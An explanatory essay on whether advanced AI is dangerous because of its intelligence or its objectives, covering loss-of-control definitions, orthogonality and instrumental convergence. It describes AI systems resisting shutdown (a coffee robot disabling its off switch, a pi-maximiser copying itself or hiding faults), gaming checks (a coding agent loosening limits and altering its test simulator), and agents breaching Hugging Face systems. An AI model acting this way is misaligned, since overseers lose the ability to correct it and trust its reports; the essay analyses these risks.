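# Is advanced AI dangerous because of its intelligence or its goals? Loss of control in AI and in other technologies

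## What the question means

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 specialists, found that experts differ widely on how likely a severe case is. Some regard even human extinction as a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People also disagree about what would make an advanced system dangerous, which matters because those who see different causes tend to propose different remedies.

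One answer is that the danger lies in the objectives of AI systems. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the real problem is a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want, rather than one that turns evil, as in films.

Another answer is that advanced AI is dangerous mainly because of its intelligence, or the abilities that come with it. Russell's article opens with a comparison that supports this answer. If gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably regret it by now. Humans bore gorillas no ill will, but being much more able was enough to endanger them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) identifies a body of writing that traces loss of control to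 dangerous capabilities and usually proposes limiting them.

Safety engineers offer an answer that singles out neither intelligence nor goals. Any powerful technology can escape its operators' control, even one with no intelligence, such as a nuclear reactor. Barrett and colleagues use a method that engineers in hazardous industries have used for decades. It treats a plant or an organisation as a set of controllers that keep some process within safe limits. When the process leaves those limits, the controllers have lost control of it. This can happen even when every component behaves as designed, because the components can still combine to cause an accident. Barrett and colleagues do not try to solve the problem of giving AI the right aims, and they call it an open question whether their framework would apply to AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

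The worry is almost as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture the British mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* quotes Turing's remark elsewhere that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing took little comfort from the idea. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with had better make certain that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". From 2014 onwards Russell restated this warning for modern AI, which engineers commonly build to pursue a fixed objective. Later writers tend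 to remember Wiener's words about purpose and forget that he was describing a machine people cannot efficiently interfere with, which is why its purpose matters so much.

### The basic terms

*Intelligence* is the ability to find and carry out effective means to an end, whatever the end is. In a self-driving car, it is the ability to find a way round a blocked road and drive it well. The *objective*, or goal, is the outcome or score that the system's behaviour tends towards, which for the car is reaching the address. Russell uses the same example to show that intelligence and goals can vary separately, since a car that becomes a better driver does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

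*Capability* is what a system can get done. It depends on intelligence, and also on speed, the number of copies and access to tools. An excellent driving program can do very little without a car, but a mediocre one running in a million cars can disrupt traffic across a country. People often use "intelligence" and "capability" interchangeably, and then misunderstand each other when they argue about whether "smarter" means "more dangerous".

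Objectives are harder to observe than skills. Designers write some of them down, but a system can also acquire one in training that nobody wrote. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still find its way around, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Even an objective that designers do write down is usually a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in that leaves out part of what people want. For example, journey time is a proxy for a good trip, but it doesn't measure whether the passenger feels sick. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

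*Misalignment* is a mismatch between the objective a system pursues and what its makers or users intended. For example, a passenger asks a self-driving car for Newport, meaning the city in Wales, and the car sets off for the town of the same name on the Isle of Wight. Misalignment is harder to judge when people's intentions conflict. Bengio and colleagues allow for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A program that helps a fraudster empty bank accounts is well aligned with its user but badly misaligned with everybody else.

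None of these terms implies that a system has a mind. A thermostat has an objective in the sense above because its behaviour tends towards a set temperature. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, warn against reading intentions into the written reasoning of AI agents, which they regard as only plausible text. Their warning applies to how we identify a system's objective, not to the observation that some systems reliably steer towards outcomes nobody wanted.

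*Containment* means limits on what a system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. A fence around a test track and a speed limiter are both containment, and they work just as well when the car has the wrong address.

### Official definitions of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control in two ways in the 2026 edition of their report. The chapter on the subject describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary uses a slightly weaker phrase, "with no clear path to regaining control", which Barrett and colleagues also quote from the 2025 edition. Both definitions are strict. Bengio and colleagues distinguish these scenarios from present cases of AI behaving in ways that nobody intended. They also limit the chapter to active loss of control, in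 which a system's own behaviour undermines oversight, and leave out the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens.

The European Union sets a lower bar for loss of control in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released on 10 July 2025. The Code defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they could later regain that ability. It lists possible sources of these risks: misalignment with what humans intend or value, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes of goal, self-replication, self-improvement, self-reasoning, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the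 Code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives a more recent definition. The Panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control as any situation where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. Its definition includes containment because it uses "constrain" instead of the EU Code's "modify". It also refers to a system rather than a model, in keeping with the Panel's finding that the governance problem is moving from models to agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

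These differences affect which incidents count as a loss of control. Suppose an agent keeps running for an afternoon despite every command to stop, until an engineer finds the right cable and pulls it out. This plausibly counts as a loss of control under the EU and UN definitions, but not under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because control was easy to regain. A reader could accept all of these definitions and still attribute the danger to objectives, intelligence or neither. The EU's list includes both aims (power-seeking, resistance to changes of goal) and abilities (self-replication, self-improvement) without ranking them.

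### Three meanings of "the source of the danger"

The "source" of a danger can mean a condition without which no harm occurs, the factor that explains why one case is harmful and another is not, or the factor best acted on, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. In a house fire, oxygen is a source in the first sense, because there would have been no fire without it. An investigator would instead name a faulty heater as the cause, because every house contains oxygen and most houses do not burn. The fire service may respond with a campaign for smoke alarms, although a missing alarm did not start the fire.

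The explanation for a difference between two cases depends on which cases are compared. Oxygen doesn't usually explain why a fire started, but it does when it leaks into a chamber that a workshop has filled with nitrogen to keep hot metal from igniting. If two AI systems are equally capable but only one has the intended objective, the objective explains why only the other does harm. Capability is the explanation when developers train a weak and a strong system on the same flawed score and only the strong one does harm. Both explanations are correct, and much of the disagreement between people who blame objectives and people who blame intelligence comes from holding different factors fixed.

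Where it is best to act is another question, because the answer depends on cost and on what people know how to change. For example, gravity is a cause of landslides, but people can't change it, so they prevent landslides in other ways.

A dispute from the autumn of 2026 shows how easily the question's meanings get mixed up. After AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, named three necessary conditions that had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Tucker and colleagues replied that the event was corporate misbehaviour, not misalignment. They argued that the system did what its makers built it to do, because agents take harmful shortcuts when they are given a fixed goal, no legitimate options, and weak or unenforced rules. Their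 account also includes a goal that led to an undesirable result and an environment that permitted it. They mainly disagree about where to act, and would use liability law to put pressure on the company before looking for technical repairs to the model. The Panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. It is more concerned about training that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, because safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. On that point the two sides do disagree about the facts, or at least about what will happen in the future.

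### The counterfactual test

One way to test whether a harm depended on a factor such as intelligence or goals is to change that factor, hold the others fixed, and ask whether the harm would still occur. If it would not, the factor was a necessary condition of that harm. Repeating the test over many cases shows which factor best explains the differences among them. The test cannot by itself show where to act, because it does not measure the cost of changing each factor.

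Applied to capability and objective, the test yields four combinations:

| | Right objective | Wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A self-driving car with the correct address that drives badly and may crash | The game-playing agent that runs to the coin's old position |
| **High capability** | AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at Go, the game it was built to win | An imagined robot, sent to fetch coffee, that disables its own off switch so that nothing can interrupt the errand |

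The coffee robot is a thought experiment Russell described in Scientific American, while the coin agent and AlphaGo are real systems. In the right-hand column, raising capability turns a harmless system into a threat. In the bottom row, changing the objective from correct to wrong does the same. The kind of harm that worries Russell therefore requires both high capability and a wrong objective, so the answer to the test is "yes" for each.

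The left-hand column shows that harm also comes from incompetence. Greater capability makes the badly driven car safer but the coffee robot more dangerous, so the effect of capability on safety depends on the objective.

Nor does it make much sense to ask what percentage of the danger each factor supplies. Suppose, as a simplification, that a severe loss of control requires all three of the conditions Bengio named. Its probability is then a product:

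P(wrong objective) × P(enough capability, given a wrong objective) × P(permissive environment, given both)

Multiplying invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.01, and halving any one of the three halves the result. No particular share of that 0.01 is due to the objective, just as no particular share of a field's area is due to its length.

The table leaves out the third term, the environment, which covers a system's access and containment. AlphaGo can only output moves on a board. The coffee robot would pose little danger if it were a simulation on a computer with no connection to anything else, whereas a crude program with a wrong objective and control of a waterworks' valves could poison a town. Bengio and colleagues break the environment down into the importance of what a system interacts with, the channels through which it can act, and the actions people have authorised it to take.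 They contrast a customer service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing, which could create new computing resources or copy a model out of its developer's control. A table that included the environment would need eight cells, and some of the low-capability ones could be dangerous.

Even with the extra dimension, the factors are not independent. Russell doubts that a firewall could hold a superintelligent machine, since nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans. According to the summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal their actions. Bengio and colleagues note that companies may face pressure to skimp on costly safeguards, including limits on access and permissions. A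 more capable system is also more tempting to connect. An experimenter in a laboratory can raise a system's capability while keeping those limits fixed, but outside the laboratory the limits tend to change as well.

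## The argument that the danger lies in the objective

Russell made the best-known argument for blaming objectives in November 2014 on the website Edge, in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier, a computer scientist, had called the fear of machines taking over a silly way of expressing anxiety about technology. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) agreed that many arguments for the danger were unconvincing, especially those about machines spontaneously developing consciousness and evil intent. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

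### From a stated objective to an extreme outcome

Russell's argument starts from what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which engineers state an objective and then build a machine that finds good ways of achieving it. Other fields divide the work in the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded debate with Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, Russell pointed out that control engineers design a controller to minimise a cost and that statisticians minimise a loss. Neither field offers much guidance on what the cost or the loss should be.

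The argument's next premise is that any statement of the objective leaves out things people care about. Russell observed in the debate that lists of human values cover only what people already argue over, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. The colour of the sky is on none of these lists because nobody proposes to change it, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. Russell thought that an objective with a thousand terms would probably still omit a million others.

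*Of myths and moonshine* describes a system that optimises a function of several variables when its objective depends on only some of them. According to Russell, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the system may produce a result that nobody would have chosen.

A system gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out. Suppose engineers tell a control system to hold the water behind a dam at a set level, with no mention of the town downstream. After heavy rain, the system can bring the level closer to the target by releasing more water. Flooded streets do not count against even a small improvement in the level, so the system keeps releasing water as long as the level improves. The system does not aim to flood the town, and a more intelligent system with the same objective would not stop any sooner.

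Russell is right to say "often", because an omitted variable moves to an extreme only if moving it helps with the objective and the system can move it. The system has no reason to repaint the dam-keeper's house, for example, because the paint doesn't affect the water level. A system that can act on the world in more ways will find more variables worth moving, so the argument is also partly about capability.

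Russell gives the example of social media companies, which built algorithms to maximise click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see. The algorithms learned to raise this rate by changing what users prefer. The objective included users' preferences only as a source of clicks. Russell also makes the much larger claim that the consequences for democracy were disastrous, but the argument does not depend on it.

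Russell compares this pattern to the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that his food became inedible when he touched it, which revealed the gap between what he asked for and what he wanted. The damage comes from a badly chosen wish and a power great enough to grant it in full, even though nobody in the story disobeys Midas or wishes him ill. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applies the comparison to what could happen when somebody gives an advanced AI a poorly thought-out prompt.

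In stories about a genie and three wishes, however, the third wish often undoes the first two, as Russell notes in Scientific American. People who notice that a machine has the wrong objective would likewise want to switch it off or rewrite the objective, and with most machines this works. Anyone who argues that a wrong objective could lead to a lasting loss of control therefore also has to explain why these corrections might fail.

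### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) offered an explanation that combines two claims. The first, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. If one axis measures intelligence and the other lists goals, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent.

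Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction and planning. He admits some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis draws support from David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about human welfare without acquiring any wish to promote it. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, though. Even if beliefs could motivate action by themselves, the thesis would hold if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

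Bostrom also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a superb planner even if he is irrational, and planning is the ability that matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

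The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply engineers could easily give a superintelligent system any goal they liked. He also thought that a machine devoted to calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. He made that judgement about engineering in 2012, before companies trained AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, and the thesis could be true even if the judgement is wrong.

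The thesis means we cannot assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be benevolent, but it does not by itself show that such a machine would be dangerous. A highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, for example, sounds odd but harmless.

The danger comes from Bostrom's other claim, *instrumental convergence*, which builds on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In 2008 Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom accepts the idea but finds the word "drive" misleading. People file tax returns because failing to would cause trouble and get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to file them. He argues that certain intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final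 goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It produces digits only while it runs. Suppose also that it can predict that its operators might switch it off, and can make this less likely, perhaps by copying itself to another computer or by hiding a fault that would worry them. On average, doing so leads to more digits than doing nothing, so a system that chooses whatever leads to the most digits will do it, even without any fear of death. More computers also mean more digits, so the system has a similar reason to take over machines that people need for other purposes.

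Setting a modest target may not solve the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count, as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it values.

People who repeat Bostrom's argument often leave out several of his qualifications. Software that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might deliberately change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent that can't easily acquire resources may not find them worth the effort. Even intelligence is not always useful. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Later mathematical work has made some of these conditions more precise.

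An AI system can also behave well for instrumental reasons. Bostrom points out that the pi system might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits. It would stop once it expected to get more digits by destroying them. Until then, people could learn very little about its final goal from its good behaviour.

Instrumental convergence complicates the claim that the danger lies in the objective. If we apply the counterfactual test and replace pi with paperclips or grains of sand, the machine still has a reason to avoid being switched off. Only an unusual kind of objective removes that reason, such as the kind Russell proposes, which gives the machine something to gain from human correction. So it makes little difference which wrong objective the machine has. An ordinary program that calculates pi on a laptop has much the same objective as Bostrom's imagined machine, but it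 is harmless because it cannot predict what its operators will do or act on the prediction.

### Why Pinker and LeCun reach the opposite conclusion

Some of the best-known sceptics also start from the premise that intelligence and goals are separate. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes Pinker's complaint that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker defines intelligence much as Bostrom does. In the Future of Life Institute debate he accepted the orthogonality thesis, which he considered a fancy name for Hume's distinction between what we want and how we get it.

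Pinker infers that a highly intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. Humans have both intelligence and the urge to dominate because they evolved through natural selection, as their ancestors competed for mates and scarce resources. Engineers have no reason to build that urge into a machine. He therefore thinks the comparison with gorillas fails, because it assumes that anything smarter than us will compete with us. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, similarly argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct.

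Russell agrees that machines have no such instinct. He and the sceptics disagree about whether harmful aims must be built in or can arise as means to the goals people do build in. In an online exchange about LeCun's article, which the French site Parlons Futur reproduced, Russell returned to the robot that fetches coffee. He argued that it needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to remove a threat to its errand, because doing so is part of the best solution for fetching the coffee. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

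Pinker offered two counterexamples in the 2020 debate. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner from dropping it into a toilet, and a honeybee dies when it stings in defence of its colony. Bostrom's claim concerns systems that plan, which an iPhone does not do, so the iPhone shows only that a complex device need not protect itself. The bee fits Bostrom's account better than Pinker's, because its behaviour serves the colony even when that requires its death. If survival is valuable only as a means, we should expect an agent to give it up whenever something else serves the goal better, which will seldom be the case for the pi system.

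When pressed, Pinker agreed that an extremely powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace. He denied that anyone competent would build one, and added that a system that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Even the simple machines we already have serve several goals. Engineers don't design a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible; they also fit brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. They also test systems before giving them control over anything important. People and the physical world are unpredictable, which makes it hard to foresee every failure, but Pinker thought this would also prevent any machine from becoming as powerful as these stories assume.

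Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. Any set of goals, once an engineer has decided how to weigh them, amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will still leave things out. He also doubted that testing could find the gaps. Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault. To test a very capable AI, engineers would have to simulate all the ways it could use the world to achieve its objective.

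Catalytic converters can support either side. Manufacturers sold cars without them for decades because clean air was not a design goal, and the omission did serious harm, as Russell would predict. But people eventually noticed the smog, governments set limits on exhaust fumes, and engineers changed the design, as Pinker would expect. The correction worked because cars could not resist it. Pinker's confidence in ordinary engineering is therefore reasonable for machines that people can correct, and the disagreement is about whether future AI systems will remain correctable.

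Russell also gave an example of correction going badly, which he took from the inventor Danny Hillis. We can think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system whose objective, something like a stream of quarterly profits, leaves out the climate. According to Russell, it has outwitted the rest of humanity, although people warned of the danger a century ago. Pinker found it simpler to say that people like energy and that fossil fuels are the most convenient source. The two explanations are compatible, since buyers also ignore damage that the price doesn't include. But an industry is only a loose model of a machine, because it consists of people, who can be ashamed or change their minds.

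Russell and Pinker's forecasts were closer than their arguments suggest. Russell told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and act on them. But he argued that people can act only if someone has first described how the failure would occur, as nuclear engineers do when they examine a reactor design.

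### Two senses of "intelligence"

Swoboda and colleagues note that critics of the idea of existential risk from AI have mostly written for newspapers, blogs and social media. One of the few scholarly exceptions is a 2021 article by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who reduce the argument for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) reports their objection that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises.

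The premise about escaping control concerns *general intelligence*, which matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant area. The orthogonality premise concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. Humans reason about ethics, so a machine that surpassed us in every area should be able to work out that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and should then adopt a better goal. Müller and Cannon tried using each sense of "intelligence" in both premises and tentatively concluded that the argument fails either way.

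Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a superintelligent machine that aims to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that the machine would realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They never suppose that it would realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on what the machine can think arbitrary.

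The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that turns the world into paperclips needs to be extremely good at achieving its goal, which is what instrumental intelligence means. He accepts that such a machine could reflect on whether to keep its goal, but it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, keeping its current goal is usually the best choice.

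Häggström gives one case in which a machine gives up its goal. The machine's goal is to produce paperclips. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The first machine changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

Häggström argues that the Go machine can consider a thought without being bound to accept it. It can consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", killing everyone is not bad as long as the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "violates the Ten Commandments", the machine can see that killing everyone is bad, but the Commandments have no bearing on its goal.

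The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent machine could not recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for that reason could not have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind.

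The assumption would be false if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. Häggström doubts that all three hold but does not rule it out. Even if they do, people might not be safe, because Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality requires maximizing pleasure, in which case a machine that followed it might convert humans into something that experiences pleasure more efficiently.

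Häggström successfully answers the charge of ambiguity. A machine that excels at prediction and planning could be beyond human control whether or not it is wise, so the whole argument needs only one sense of "intelligence". But his reply establishes only that a machine with a fixed and harmful final goal is possible. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, credited to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that a machine's goals might drift as it reflects and settle at one of a limited number of end points. We cannot determine by conceptual analysis which of these descriptions fits the systems that developers build.

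### Does understanding a command mean caring about its purpose?

A related objection is that only a stupid machine would carry out an absurd command literally. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019) that discussions of superhuman AI suffer from flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

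Archer and Suhendra (2026) develop this objection most fully in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. Ken Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They begin with chess engines, which can beat any human without recognizing when a game is pointless. Engines don't need to recognize this because chess is a closed world, in which the goal is fixed and every situation is a legal position. The real world is open, so anything competent in it has to cope with situations that nobody anticipated. Humans do this by stepping back when events frustrate a plan and asking whether the plan still makes sense. Archer and Suhendra regard this ability as part of what makes intelligence general, so they consider an all-powerful general intelligence that mindlessly carries out an absurd order to be a contradiction.

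They apply this to recent incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which they say show the limits of present AI's generality. They describe language models as "plot extenders" that continue a story the context has already started and cannot detect when it has become absurd. Giving a model a body or tools does not by itself change this.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had earlier made a similar objection. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell replied that the machine may well be aware of the problems, but that they are "none of its concern" if its objective does not include them.

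Human behaviour supports Russell here. A good tax adviser understands why parliament passed a rule and uses this to help a client avoid it. A fraudster is more convincing the better he understands what his victim hopes for. Understanding what someone wants is useful to both their friends and their enemies. If understanding a purpose does not make people care about it, we have no reason to assume it would make a machine care.

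Archer and Suhendra could answer that general intelligence, as they use the term, includes taking responsibility for one's plans as well as understanding. But people who question a plan need a standard to judge it by, and they often use the aims they already have. A burglar who reflects on a failed break-in may give up crime or buy better tools. Archer and Suhendra could also reserve the term "general intelligence" for agents that reflect in the right way, but a system that didn't qualify could still break into a company's servers. Bostrom warned against this kind of reassurance when he wrote that a system may fall short of demanding standards of reason and still strongly influence the world.

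Their objection works better against a simple version of the Midas story, in which the machine ruins everything by taking its instructions too literally. Current language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, and if someone asks one for coffee, it can infer that the person does not want anybody hurt. As systems improve, they should misunderstand us less. But a system could understand a request and still pursue something else. It will reliably do what its users mean only if doing so is part of its objective or serves it, and for present systems that depends largely on what their training rewarded.

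## What capability adds to a wrong objective

Suppose a machine divides ten units of a resource between two uses, x and y. People value the result at √x + √y, so they want some of each, and each extra unit of either adds less value than the last. The engineers forget about y and tell the machine to maximize x. It starts with 3 units in x and 7 in y.

| | x | y | Value to people (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
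| Starting point | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| Weak optimiser | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| Strong optimiser | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A weak optimiser that finds a way to move three units leaves people slightly better off, while a strong one that moves all seven leaves them much worse off. Both have the same wrong objective, so the difference in outcome comes from capability. A better objective would also have prevented the harm, because a strong optimiser of √x + √y would have stopped at the best split, 5 units each, worth 4.47.

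The weak optimiser helps only because people began with too little x. People also want x to increase until it reaches 5. Beyond that, the value to people falls, slowly at first. The value returns to its starting level when x reaches 7, and moving the last unit harms people more than twice as much as moving the previous two combined. An engineer who watched the machine take x from 3 to 5 would have had no reason to doubt the objective. If people had begun with 7 units of x, even the weak optimiser would have harmed them from its first step.

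### How much a designer would have to specify

A real objective covers far more than two variables, and designers can try to add what they left out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to supply before a very capable agent could pursue the objective safely.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer's true preferences assign every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complicated to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy score. That score depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about, which is what the researchers mean by "consequentialist". Training a system to imitate what people do would not count. The designer must choose the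 proxy before the agent learns what the environment allows.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots that know nothing about what people want. The first is a humanoid controlled by an untrained neural network, so it knows nothing about the world either. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent, knows the world very well, and maximises a randomly chosen objective. It would rearrange the world into whatever state scores highest, and that state would probably contain little that anyone values. Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold somewhere between these two results and call anything below it catastrophic. By this definition, only a competent agent is likely to cause a catastrophe.

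Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the designer's true preferences that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Here it compares the safety threshold with roughly what people could expect from an agent that maximises a random objective. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

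The two factors multiply because the designer has to specify a safe outcome and a list of safe fallbacks. If the agent finds that it can't achieve the first outcome, it will choose whatever the proxy ranks next, which could be disastrous. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about a million of them before it finds one it can achieve, and the designer has to make sure that they are all safe.

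Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The company could rule out both tricks once it knew about them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

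They estimate that fully describing a single outcome, with every future prompt and log, might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. These estimates are informal, and the theorem gives much smaller numbers under other assumptions. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the figure for a random objective is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the minimum is then 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photograph. The minimum becomes astronomical only if safe outcomes are far rarer or far harder to attain. Picking out a safe outcome can also take much less information than describing it, just as the phrase "any book about gardening" is much shorter than the books it refers to.

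The theorem also assumes that an agent can't learn anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. An agent that learned it was bad to flood Paris would learn nothing about whether it was bad to flood Lyon. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything in a group has the same value. They argue that the minimum could remain very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the second version still assumes that the values of different groups are independent, and human preferences have more structure than that. A rule against killing people, for example, excludes outcomes in many groups.

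Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether small errors in learned values would be so damaging in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She is responding to the claim that human values are fragile because leaving out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs almost never forget the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, people leave out the dislike of boredom when they try to write down human values by hand, but a system that learned values from data might make only small errors.

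Her comparison is reassuring about systems that produce typical examples of what they have learned. But a strong optimiser looks for the outcome with the highest score, which may be unlike anything in its training data. In the numerical example, "more x is better" holds for every case up to x = 5, so a system could learn it from many accurate observations and still raise x to 10. How much a small error matters therefore depends on how hard the system searches.

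### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent's capability is limited. They consider an agent that starts from harmless, uninformed behaviour and is penalised for departing from it. A single setting, which they call optimisation pressure, determines how far it will depart from that behaviour for a higher score. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and pressure produces a better result than the harmless starting point. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The weak optimiser that stops at x = 6 is a simple example.

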